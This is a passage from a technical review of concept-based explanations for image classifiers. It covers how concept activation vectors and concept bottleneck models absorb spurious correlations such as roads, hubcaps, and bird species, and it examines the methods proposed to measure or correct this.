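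For "car", the overlap was 7 per cent lower than average on roads and 11 per cent higher in fields, although cars are usually on roads. The detector may have learned to treat road as evidence of a car, in which case it would mark the road as well and reduce the overlap. Or the road photographs may have contained cars of their own. The researchers had removed backgrounds in which another network detected the object, but they concede that this filter makes mistakes. Their warning that such detectors may miss animals on roads has weaker support than the abstract suggests, because the overlap for "red fox" fell on roads by only 0.9 per cent with one type of detector and 2.4 per cent with the other.

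Schwalbe and colleagues also trained detectors on pasted pictures, which is more useful to an auditor. These detectors did clearly better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per training picture worked no better than using one. The networks had not changed, so at least part of the fault must have come from the concept images. If such a detector still fails on some backgrounds, the network itself may be the cause.

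### Roads under cars and sky above buildings

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also enlarged and smoothed the positive evidence φₚ⁺ and drew it over each photograph to make what they call a concept localisation map. The map resembles the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag, but it explains a concept detector rather than the network's final answer.

For "car", the standard detector's map was brightest along the bottom of the vehicle, over the wheels and the road beneath them. The road is clearly spurious, but the wheels are harder to classify. A car without its wheels is still a car, so by the researchers' criterion wheels are as spurious for "car" as hubcaps are for "wheel". Few auditors, though, would object to a car detector that responded to wheels.

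For "building", the map often lit up in the upper left corner. The researchers suspect that the detector was using sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They find it odd that the rest of the sky stayed dark, and suggest that the network can locate the corners from the blank border added around each picture. The pattern may also have a simpler cause. Buildings often fill the middle of a photograph while sky shows in the corners, so a detector with a separate weight for each position could improve its accuracy by relying on the corners. Pooling prevents the detector from weighting positions separately, and it did make the pattern much rarer. Some of the pattern remained, which gives the researchers' explanation some support.

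Sorting photographs by their score, as Kim and colleagues had recommended, was less informative here. The top pictures for "car" contained cars, roads and buildings, so it was unclear which of the three had raised the score. The corner would have been even harder to spot this way.

Detectors with these faults can still be partly right. For "dog", the researchers computed TCAV scores for all 1,000 of ResNet50's classes. A step along the "dog" vector raised the score for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time. It raised the score for most other classes about half the time, as it should for an irrelevant concept. All the types of detector showed this pattern, but it was absent in several late layers, even though concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers. Choosing the layer where a detector is most accurate may therefore be a mistake.

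### One network, two explanations

If detectors pick up whatever surrounds the object in their examples, that would help account for the conflicting explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues got from different sets of images. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both sets are part of Broden.

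Their simplest method predicts the network's answer from a list of the objects in the photograph, using as few objects as possible. These were the objects with the most weight:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
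| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

An auditor with only the Pascal photographs might report that the network uses the presence of dogs to identify corn fields. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. The two sets differ in other ways too. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

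The researchers also labelled individual units of the network by the objects that activate them. Of 123 units, 69 received clearly different labels from the two datasets. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A unit can respond to several things, but only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both objects. This check is weakened by the datasets' use of different names for the same object. ADE20k has "autobus" where Pascal has "bus", so a search for "bus" in ADE20k may find nothing even if the unit responds to buses.

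Concept activation vectors also differed. For 32 common concepts, the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity of 0.087. The similarity was 0.147 for "car", 0.161 for "building" and slightly negative for "sofa". The detectors still worked well on their own datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal.

The similarity of 0.087 can't be compared directly with the 0.62 from the horse-free "horse" detectors, because the networks, layers and training procedures were different and the two "car" detectors had no photographs in common. The two figures therefore don't show that a detector is more similar to one trained without the object than to one trained on different photographs of it. A low similarity also doesn't mean that two detectors classify photographs differently, since many directions can separate the same examples. Testing the ADE20k detectors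 on Pascal's photographs would have shown whether they do, but the paper gives no such figures. The low similarity still matters for TCAV, because the score depends on the direction of the vector, and an auditor could get different TCAV scores from two equally accurate detectors.

Some concepts may be especially prone to this. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well a linear detector could recognise each concept with how well the network recognised the scenes, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3) by toilets (39.9), showers (18.8), countertops (12.6), bathtubs (11.1) and screen doors (9.6). If bathrooms are easier to recognise than anything in them, the network probably doesn't find the toilet first and infer the bathroom from it. The comparison favours the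 scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them and only a linear detector was trained for each concept. Still, a "toilet" detector could easily learn to recognise the bathroom instead. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' list of similar pairs, the two closest are "toilet" with "countertop" and "toilet" with "towel".

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data. This avoids explaining a "corn field" prediction by the presence of dogs, which rarely appeared in the network's training images of corn fields. But the concept images then also share the training data's correlations, such as hubcaps on nearly every wheel.

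## Beards and neckties: separating concepts that occur together

An auditor who can't find enough pictures of bare wheels may try to repair the wheel vector after training it. Researchers have tried such repairs with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in these portraits because both are common in pictures of men, and CAVs trained separately for the two point in similar directions. Such a CAV is entangled, meaning that it also responds to a second concept.

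### Turning the vectors to a right angle

Suppose one unit in a layer responds to neckties and another to beards, and the entangled CAVs are (0.8, 0.6) for "necktie" and (0.6, 0.8) for "beard". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. A step along the necktie vector then increases the beard unit's activation three-quarters as much as the necktie unit's.

The simplest repair is to subtract the necktie vector's projection onto the beard vector:

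(0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168).

Scaled to length 1, this is (0.8, −0.6). It is at a right angle to the beard vector, but a step along it now adds a necktie and removes a beard. The projection isolates the necktie only if the beard vector has no necktie component. With a beard vector of (0, 1), the result would have been (1, 0), a pure necktie vector.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, don't assume that any of the vectors is clean. They adjust all of them together to minimise

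L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the usual loss, which is low when each vector fits its own concept. The rows of C are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of their cosine similarities. I is the same table for vectors that are all at right angles, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty term is 2 × 0.96², or about 1.84, and it falls to 0 when the two vectors are at a right angle. If both vectors turn by the same amount to get there, they end at the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

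That works because the two vectors were equally contaminated. Suppose instead that the wheel vector is (0.6, 0.8), as in the first example, and the hubcap vector is pure, at (0, 1). Turning both by the same angle until they are perpendicular moves them to about (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). The wheel vector still contains some hubcap, and the hubcap vector now has a negative wheel component, so the presence of a wheel lowers the hubcap score. A right angle therefore doesn't prove that either vector is pure.

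On CelebA and a set of synthetic birds, the method made the vectors orthogonal or very nearly so, with little change in average AUROC. A moderate α raised the average slightly, but a very large one reduced it drastically. Among the CelebA attributes, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most.

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for whether a vector points in the right direction, which is questionable here. In CelebA, neckties help predict beards, so a beard vector that stops responding to neckties may score lower because it isolates beards better.

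Their tests of inserting and removing concepts are more direct. For insertion, they used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and generates a picture from the code. Adding the original necktie vector to the code produced neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The adjusted vector added the necktie with much less change to the face. They show this only in a handful of example pictures and don't report how often it worked.

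To test removal, the researchers stamped a time on 40 per cent of the blond portraits and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. Removing the original timestamp vector from the network's activations helped only slightly on stamped pictures and clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the network did well on both.

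### When two concepts belong together

A right angle suits beards and neckties because neither is part of the other. Some other pairs in CelebA are related by more than coincidence. Its beard label is actually "no beard", and it also has a label for "goatee", which is a kind of beard. "Smiling" and "high cheekbones" have similar vectors, probably in part because a smile lifts the cheeks. Grey hair is a real sign that someone is not young. Forcing all 40 vectors apart treats these relations as coincidences too, and may remove some of what the concepts mean. This could be why "young" lost the most, although the paper doesn't give a reason.

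In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) acknowledge a limit of their own method, which requires concept vectors to be at right angles. They conclude that such vectors can represent independent concepts and, approximately, mutually exclusive ones, but not positively correlated ones. For example, a car has wheels, so the activations for a car may need a positive component along the "car wheel" direction.

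Making concept vectors orthogonal also loses information when the concepts are mutually exclusive. Nicolson and colleagues found that a CAV for "red" also represents "not green" and "not blue". Three such vectors can be 120 degrees apart. But when n vectors are spread as widely as possible, the cosine between any two is −1/(n − 1). For 40 vectors, that is about −0.03, or 91.5 degrees, so making a large group orthogonal loses very little.

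Theory partly supports the objection. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives near-right angles between vectors for unrelated concepts, which gives no reason to impose them on related ones. But the angle between two vectors may not show whether their concepts are related. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined mathematical concepts in two language models, using vectors estimated from whitened activations. The cosine similarity between a concept and its more general parent was about 0.1, barely higher than for unrelated concepts, so forcing vectors like these to be at right angles would remove little from them.

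Whether the wheel vector should be at a right angle to a pure hubcap vector depends on the definition of a wheel. It should be under the UN regulation, which doesn't count a hubcap as part of a wheel. Under the Stanford definition a hubcap is a part, and a right angle would remove it from the wheel vector. The photographs, and so the loss, could be identical in both cases. Adding "rim" to the list of concepts would create another problem. In the two-unit example, the only direction at a right angle to the rim is the hubcap's, so the penalty would push the wheel vector towards the feature the auditor wanted to exclude.

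Erogullari and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they offer a version of the loss in which chosen pairs get their own weight, β. A β above 1 enforces the right angle more strictly for those pairs, and a β between 0 and 1 relaxes it. They suggest targeting the most strongly correlated pairs, which is risky because concepts that share a part are likely to be among them. An auditor could instead relax the penalty for wheel and rim and tighten it for wheel and hubcap, but would first have to decide what counts as a wheel.

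### Averages cancel noise but keep the hubcap

Noise can also make a vector point the wrong way. Suppose the necktie unit also responds to bright pictures, and a second unit measures brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, giving the direction (1, −1). This direction detects neckties well because the brightness cancels out, but a step along it darkens the picture as well as adding a necktie.

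Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore recommend what they call pattern-based CAVs. If a stands for the activations and t for the concept label (1 or 0), the vector is

v = cov(a, t) / var(t) = (average a with the concept) − (average a without it).

This is the difference of averages from the first worked example. If pictures with and without neckties are equally bright on average, the difference is (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues prove that noise unrelated to the label doesn't change the expected vector.

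To test this, they added timestamps to skin photographs and brightened some X-rays of hands. They then compared each vector with the actual change in activations between the same picture without and with the feature. Pattern-based CAVs matched this change better than classifiers did in every convolutional layer of one network, although the classifiers separated the examples better. The pattern-based CAVs were also less affected when some labels were wrong or examples were few. In a similar test, *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity with the average change of above 0.9 for pattern-based CAVs and below 0.6 for the classifiers.

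These results seem to conflict with those for the 148 everyday objects, where differences of averages did worst on new backgrounds and more photographs didn't help. But the two studies concern different errors. If the concept and its companion each add a fixed amount to the activations, the expected difference of averages is

v = c + (p₁ − p₀) s,

where c is the change due to the concept, s is the change due to the companion, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positive and negative examples that contain the companion. Noise is about equally common in both groups, so it cancels out, and more completely with more pictures. If 99 of 100 wheels have hubcaps and none of the negatives do, 0.99s remains however many pictures the auditor adds.

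Pahde and colleagues' proof assumes that the noise is independent of the label, and they leave correlated concepts to future work. The original necktie vector that added moustaches was itself a pattern-based concept activation vector (CAV).

Better pictures can deal with both errors. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (*Reactive Model Correction*, 2024) computed a pattern-based CAV for a green box in pictures of birds. Its average cosine similarity to the actual change caused by the box was 0.56 with ordinary examples and 0.82 with pairs of pictures that differed only in the box. The comparison favours the pairs, because the average difference between paired pictures is the average of the changes being measured. Still, an auditor who can photograph the same wheels with and without their hubcaps should do so.

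### Correcting a network with an impure vector

Some researchers use CAVs to repair a network that relies on a shortcut, and here an impure vector does more damage than in an audit. The simplest correction, and the one in the timestamp experiment, replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z)),

where v is the shortcut's CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the average for pictures without the shortcut. Suppose the first unit responds to timestamps and the second to blond hair, and the timestamp vector is (0.8, 0.6). A clean picture of a blond person has activations (0, 5), and z is (0, 1). The correction changes the activations to (−1.92, 3.56), weakening the hair signal in a picture that never had a timestamp.

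This can make real networks much less accurate. Dreyer and colleagues studied networks that had learned from CelebA to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair. Removing the collar direction cut one network's accuracy on its clean test set from 93.7 to 56.6 per cent, but hardly changed the accuracy of two others. The researchers propose fine-tuning the network with an added penalty, S(x)², where S(x) is the rate of change that TCAV uses. This trains the network to stop responding to the direction without deleting it. After fine-tuning, the first network's accuracy was 93.6 per cent on the clean set and rose from 82.8 to 92.6 per cent on pictures with collars.

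The penalty can also apply to only one class, so a network can learn to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench, a kind of fish, and still use similar features to recognise a digital clock.

The choice of vector matters for this method too. When Pahde and colleagues used it to counter the planted timestamps, a pattern-based CAV raised one network's accuracy on timestamped skin images from 28 to 69 per cent, while a CAV taken from a classifier raised it to 37 per cent at most. The pattern-based CAV's advantage was much smaller for three other networks.

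Bareeva and colleagues keep the simple correction but apply it only when it seems necessary. One condition is that the network has predicted a class linked to the shortcut, and another is that a detector finds the shortcut in the picture. Their example is a horse classifier that relies on striped hurdles. Suppressing the hurdle direction in every picture might also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras.

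The tests used synthetic birds of ten classes, with ten background objects as shortcuts, and skin photographs with three real artefacts, such as plasters. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures. "Conditional" means both conditions had to hold.

| Network | Birds, uncorrected | Birds, always corrected | Birds, conditional | Skin, uncorrected | Skin, always corrected | Skin, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
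| ResNet18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

Correcting every bird picture left two of the networks with accuracy below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The conditional version prevented nearly all of this damage, partly because it does not alter most clean pictures. Its effect on the shortcuts was modest. In ResNet18, the share of the evidence from the planted objects fell from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent.

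The conditions can also fail to trigger the correction. When the researchers added a bright reflection to every skin picture, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1 per cent without correction, 56.8 per cent with constant correction and only 27.4 per cent with conditional correction. The detector that decides when to correct can also be confounded. For example, a hubcap detector that responds to wheels will trigger the correction for bare wheels.

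Later work tries to remove a concept completely while sparing related concepts. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that several gentler methods, including the conditional one, no longer guarantee that the concept is hidden from every linear classifier, and it tries to keep that guarantee. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), which works on image generators, estimates which parts of the removal direction overlap with concepts worth keeping and gives those parts less weight. This usually spares the other concepts but sometimes erases the target less thoroughly, especially when the target looks like a concept being kept.

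*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared several correction methods on small, heavily confounded image datasets. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images to break the spurious correlation and retrains the network on the altered versions. It was also the only one that didn't need labels showing which images contained the confounder.

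## Bird attributes: models that name a beak they cannot see

An auditor who finds a bad concept activation vector can discard it and train another. That is harder with a concept bottleneck model, because its concept detectors are part of the network and its label predictions depend on them. Researchers usually test these models on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, or CUB, with attributes such as "short bill" as the concepts. A "short bill" detector trained on CUB can learn to infer the attribute from the bird's species without using the bill in the photograph, just as a wheel detector can learn to rely on hubcaps.

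### One set of answers per species

CUB's original labels describe individual photographs. For each one, a single online worker marked which of 312 attributes were present and how certain each answer was. The results are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species and dropped the attributes found in too few species, which left 112. Work on bottleneck models commonly uses this version, which gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. If most pictures of a species show a short bill, the label is "short bill" even for a bird with its head behind a branch.

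Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model can therefore get every concept right by identifying the species and looking up the answers. Even a model that often gets the species wrong can score well on concepts. If it names the right species 73 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers share 80 per cent of their attributes with the right species, its concept accuracy is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.80, or about 95 per cent. An ordinary bottleneck model that the researchers trained got 72.6 per cent of the species and 94.8 per cent of the concepts right. A model could get such results without being able to see a bill, although the 80 per cent is an assumption and the close match doesn't prove that the real model worked this way.

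Saralajew and colleagues offer more telling evidence by comparing the two sets of labels: the species labels and the per-picture labels agree on only about 82 per cent of the image–attribute pairs. They argue that a model reporting only what each picture shows would therefore score about 82 per cent on the species labels, so anything well above that must come from naming attributes that are typical of the species but not visible. This argument is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, and a model that identified visible attributes more accurately than the workers would match the species labels more often. But agreement rose only to 84 per cent for the answers that workers were most certain of, so hesitant guesses explain little of the disagreement.

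### Erasing the bill

The most direct test is to remove the bill from the picture. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained a network on the 112 concepts and then edited a bird photograph. When they removed the bill, the network still gave high scores to "black bill", "bill shorter than head" and "all-purpose bill shape". Two of the three scores stayed high even when they removed the whole head. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, since someone has to edit each real photograph by hand.

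Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, automated the test. They call the part of a picture that is needed to judge a concept its local region. Let gⱼ(x) be the model's score for concept j in picture x, and let Mⱼ(x) be the same picture with the local region of j blacked out. Their masking metric has two parts:

relevant masking = average of |gⱼ(Mⱼ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|

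irrelevant masking = average of |gⱼ(Mₖ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|,

where k is a concept whose region doesn't overlap that of j. A good "tail colour" detector should react strongly when the tail disappears and hardly at all when the head does. The table gives the results for CUB and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and a probabilistic model also represents its uncertainty.

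| Model | CUB, own part hidden | CUB, other part hidden | COCO, own object hidden | COCO, other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Which part of the bird was missing made almost no difference. The masks may have left some of a part visible, but larger masks over the tail didn't change confident predictions much either.

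The other two metrics look for the largest change in a concept's score that something irrelevant can cause. Locality leakage is

average over j of max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

where x′ can be any picture that matches x inside the local region of j. Locality intervention has the same form, but x′ must be a real picture from the dataset with the same true value for concept j. Raman and colleagues measured locality leakage on simple drawings with a triangle or a square in each position, chosen independently, so there was no correlation to exploit. Every network identified the shapes perfectly, yet the leakage was at least 0.4, and it exceeded 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Since x′ can contain any pattern of pixels, this proves only that something elsewhere in the picture could change the score. Locality intervention is more realistic, and it fell when the training pictures contained more combinations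 of concepts. With half of the available combinations it was 0.06 on drawings with eight shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models, partly because these reduced locality leakage on the drawings from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. The bird results make this recommendation doubtful, because the two models' scores hardly changed when anything was hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found the same when they blurred the relevant part of the bird. A concept embedding model's score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random patch. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so it affected the model's answer but barely affected the concept scores that are supposed to explain that answer.

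To find out what a detector uses in place of the right part, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. When they trained it on species labels, the patch was close to the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The model often used the head for concepts about the body, wings and tail, presumably because heads are good clues to the species. With per-picture labels, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body. Only the labels differed, so the majority vote is the likely cause of the change. Even with per-picture labels, the patch was correct in only 8 per cent of cases for tails and 4 per cent for legs.

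### Rings and balls

A model can also use one attribute to predict another. In CUB, a blue forehead nearly always comes with a blue crown, and 119 of the attribute pairs that Heidemann and colleagues examined had a correlation above 0.6. They found that, for strongly correlated pairs, a model was less accurate on pictures with only one of the two attributes than on pictures with both or neither.

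Raman and colleagues offer a theorem about such substitutes. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has s clues to an unknown one, each of the form "if the forehead is blue, the crown is blue". Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α and applies to at least a share β of the pictures. The model uses the first clue that applies and answers "absent" if none does. The theorem puts its error at no more than

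α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and four clues, the error limit is about 11 per cent, and the model never has to look at the crown. However, the proof multiplies probabilities as if the clues applied independently, an assumption that the theorem doesn't state and bird attributes often violate. Suppose three known attributes always occur together, in half of the pictures. The unknown attribute is always present when they are, and is present at random in half of the other pictures. The formula gives an error limit of 12.5 per cent, but any model using only these clues will be wrong at least 25 per cent of the time. The practical point still holds, because an attribute that matches another in 97 per cent of pictures can replace it with an error of 3 per cent.

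Heidemann and colleagues controlled the correlation by generating pictures of two to four objects, chosen from six shapes, and varying how often a torus (a ring) appeared with an icosphere (a ball made of flat faces). They tested the networks on pictures in which the shapes appeared independently. The networks always recognised the torus, but their accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or a lower correlation when there was less training data. The drop did not appear on a test set with the same correlation as the training set.

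When the torus and icosphere always appeared together, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere. With cubes and spheres, the network learned both badly, at 66.1 and 78.4 per cent. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy also fell for cylinders, to 77.2 per cent, although cylinders were independent of both. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder figure by 21 points, which suggests that the shared network had failed to learn features that cubes and cylinders have in common.

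The researchers also gave more weight in training to pictures that contained only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent for icospheres and, in a different pair, from 75.6 to 83.2 per cent for cubes. Extra weight has no effect on a max-margin detector, but real networks may stop training well before they reach the max-margin solution. There were also plenty of these pictures to learn from. If each shape is in half of the pictures, about 3 per cent of them, or 300 out of 10,000, contain only one of the two at a correlation of 0.94. At a correlation of 1, no pictures contain only one shape, so the method can't be used.

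### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Blacking out a bird's tail makes the picture unnatural. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead changes one attribute of a bird and keeps the rest, which breaks the link between species and attribute. The benchmark has 38,400 generated pictures, covering 33 CUB species and 32 new attributes in 768 combinations.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could more easily have a yellow crown. In the early steps, their method averages the changes to the two pictures where those changes are similar, and later it lets the pictures diverge. For each combination, they made 500 pictures, kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored as most likely to show the new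 attribute, and had people check a sample.

The table shows how often each model reported the new attribute and how often it still reported the one that was no longer there. The last column gives each model's accuracy for the same attributes on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Reports new attribute | Reports old attribute | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, two stages trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
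| Bottleneck model, two stages trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate training, per-picture labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| One network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The two models with the best accuracy on CUB reported the old attribute more often than the new one, as the first two columns of figures show. This comparison is more informative than the result Bader and colleagues stress, which is that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. A coin toss is a poor baseline because a model that rarely reports any attribute will fall below it, and the networks trained on one concept each answered "absent" almost every time.

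The researchers conclude that the models infer attributes from the species. But a model that only looked up "blue jay" would report the old attribute nearly every time and the new one almost never. The actual figures, 48 and 41 per cent, suggest that this is not the full explanation. The model may associate the altered bird with a different species, or it may be less reliable on generated pictures in general. Results for generated birds with no attribute changed would help to separate these explanations, but the paper compares the altered birds with real photographs.

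*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, November 2026) gives SUB results for six types of bottleneck model, including several newer designs. The models detected the new attribute in 28 to 34 per cent of cases and predicted the old one in 39 to 50 per cent. The concept embedding model's figures, 33 and 48 per cent, fell within these ranges, so its better result in the earlier study may have come from how it was trained.

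General vision-language models did somewhat better. Bader and colleagues had six of them, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, choose among the possible values of an attribute. The models picked the new value in 39 to 47 per cent of cases and the old value in 18 to 27 per cent. Guessing would pick the new value 9 per cent of the time, and people picked it 92 per cent of the time. The researchers used InternVL-2.5-8B to filter the pictures and discarded those where it got the new attribute wrong. Its perfect score on the remaining pictures is therefore not a fair one, but the people who checked them nearly always agreed with it, which shows that a model can sometimes recognise an attribute that doesn't fit the species.

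### Information hidden in the decimals

The concept scores in bottleneck models can also carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a collection that contained no 4s or 5s. The right answer was always no, so correct answers to these concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores did so with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The scores were decimals that depended on how far each digit was from counting as a 4 or a 5, and the second network used these differences.

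Leakage gets worse when the concepts leave out something the label depends on. In another test, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had outputs for only two. A network given the true values of those two could predict the label with an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because training had pushed information about the third concept into the other two scores.

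A wheel detector that responds to hubcaps has a different fault. If it outputs only 0 or 1, it can't carry extra information in decimals, but it still detects hubcaps. Conversely, a detector that outputs either 0.97 or 0.98 for every wheel and 0 for everything else always identifies wheels correctly, yet the rest of the model could use the last digit to determine whether the car is a taxi.

Removing leakage does not ensure that a bird model detects attributes correctly. Alshami and colleagues measured leakage as the information a concept score gives about the species beyond what the true concept label gives. Their three models that pass on only yes-or-no answers had almost no leakage, but on SUB they detected the new attribute in only 31 to 34 per cent of cases.

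Rounding the scores doesn't hide the species either, since a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify it. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the species from an ordinary bottleneck model's concept scores. It was right 69.0 per cent of the time with the original scores and 68.5 per cent with the rounded ones.

### What impurity scores miss

The oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compares what each output reveals about the other concepts with what the true labels reveal. It considers one output at a time, so it can miss information that is spread over several. The same paper proposes a niche impurity score for that case. For each concept i and threshold β, the niche is the set of outputs whose correlation with the concept, ignoring its sign, is above β. NIᵢ(β) is the AUROC with which a classifier can predict the concept from the outputs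 outside its niche. Averaging over the k concepts and all thresholds gives

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σᵢ NIᵢ(β) dβ.

A score of 0.5 means that the outputs outside the niches reveal nothing, and 1 means that they reveal everything.

Suppose a model has outputs for three independent concepts, "wheel", "red" and "night". The last digits of the "wheel" and "red" scores each look random, but they match whenever the picture was taken at night. The two scores together completely reveal "night", but either one alone reveals nothing about it, so the oracle score is 0. Both scores are outside the niche for "night", so "night" contributes 1 to the average, while the other two concepts contribute 0.5 each. The resulting niche score of about 0.67 shows the leak that the oracle score misses.

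The niche score does not detect the hubcap problem. Suppose the concepts are "wheel" and "hubcap" in the 200 invented photographs from the first example, and both detectors respond only to hubcaps. Both outputs have a correlation of 0.94 with "wheel", so they stay inside its niche at nearly every threshold, and the score is about 0.51. Two flawless detectors would score slightly worse, at 0.53.

Experiments have also found that impurity scores can fail to track leakage. On drawings with two shapes, Raman and colleagues found that both scores stayed low and nearly constant as networks got deeper, while locality leakage varied widely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that, in the pairs of models it compared, the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose, although the score should have risen too.

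### Crossing out the bad concepts

A person could review a bottleneck model's concepts and remove the spurious ones, since each concept has a name or pictures attached. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to do this for PIP-Net, which shows each concept as a set of image patches, and for a post-hoc bottleneck model, which describes each one in words, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". On Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, students reviewing the same model agreed on 97.9 per cent of the patches but only 51.4 per cent of the verbal concepts.

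Removing the concepts was not enough. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds.

| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

After the usual retraining, the post-hoc model replaced the lost background concepts with others, such as "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug, the researchers' own method, tries to prevent this by reweighting the training pictures using the removed concepts' scores. It shuffles the labels to break their link with those scores, then trains a classifier to tell shuffled score-label pairs from real ones. If η is the probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture's weight is η/(1 − η). Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 90 per cent of waterbirds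 and 10 per cent of landbirds are on water. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. The method also mixes images of the unwanted concepts into pictures with low weights. For the post-hoc model, reweighting alone did about as well, at 55.6 per cent, and results varied a lot between sessions.

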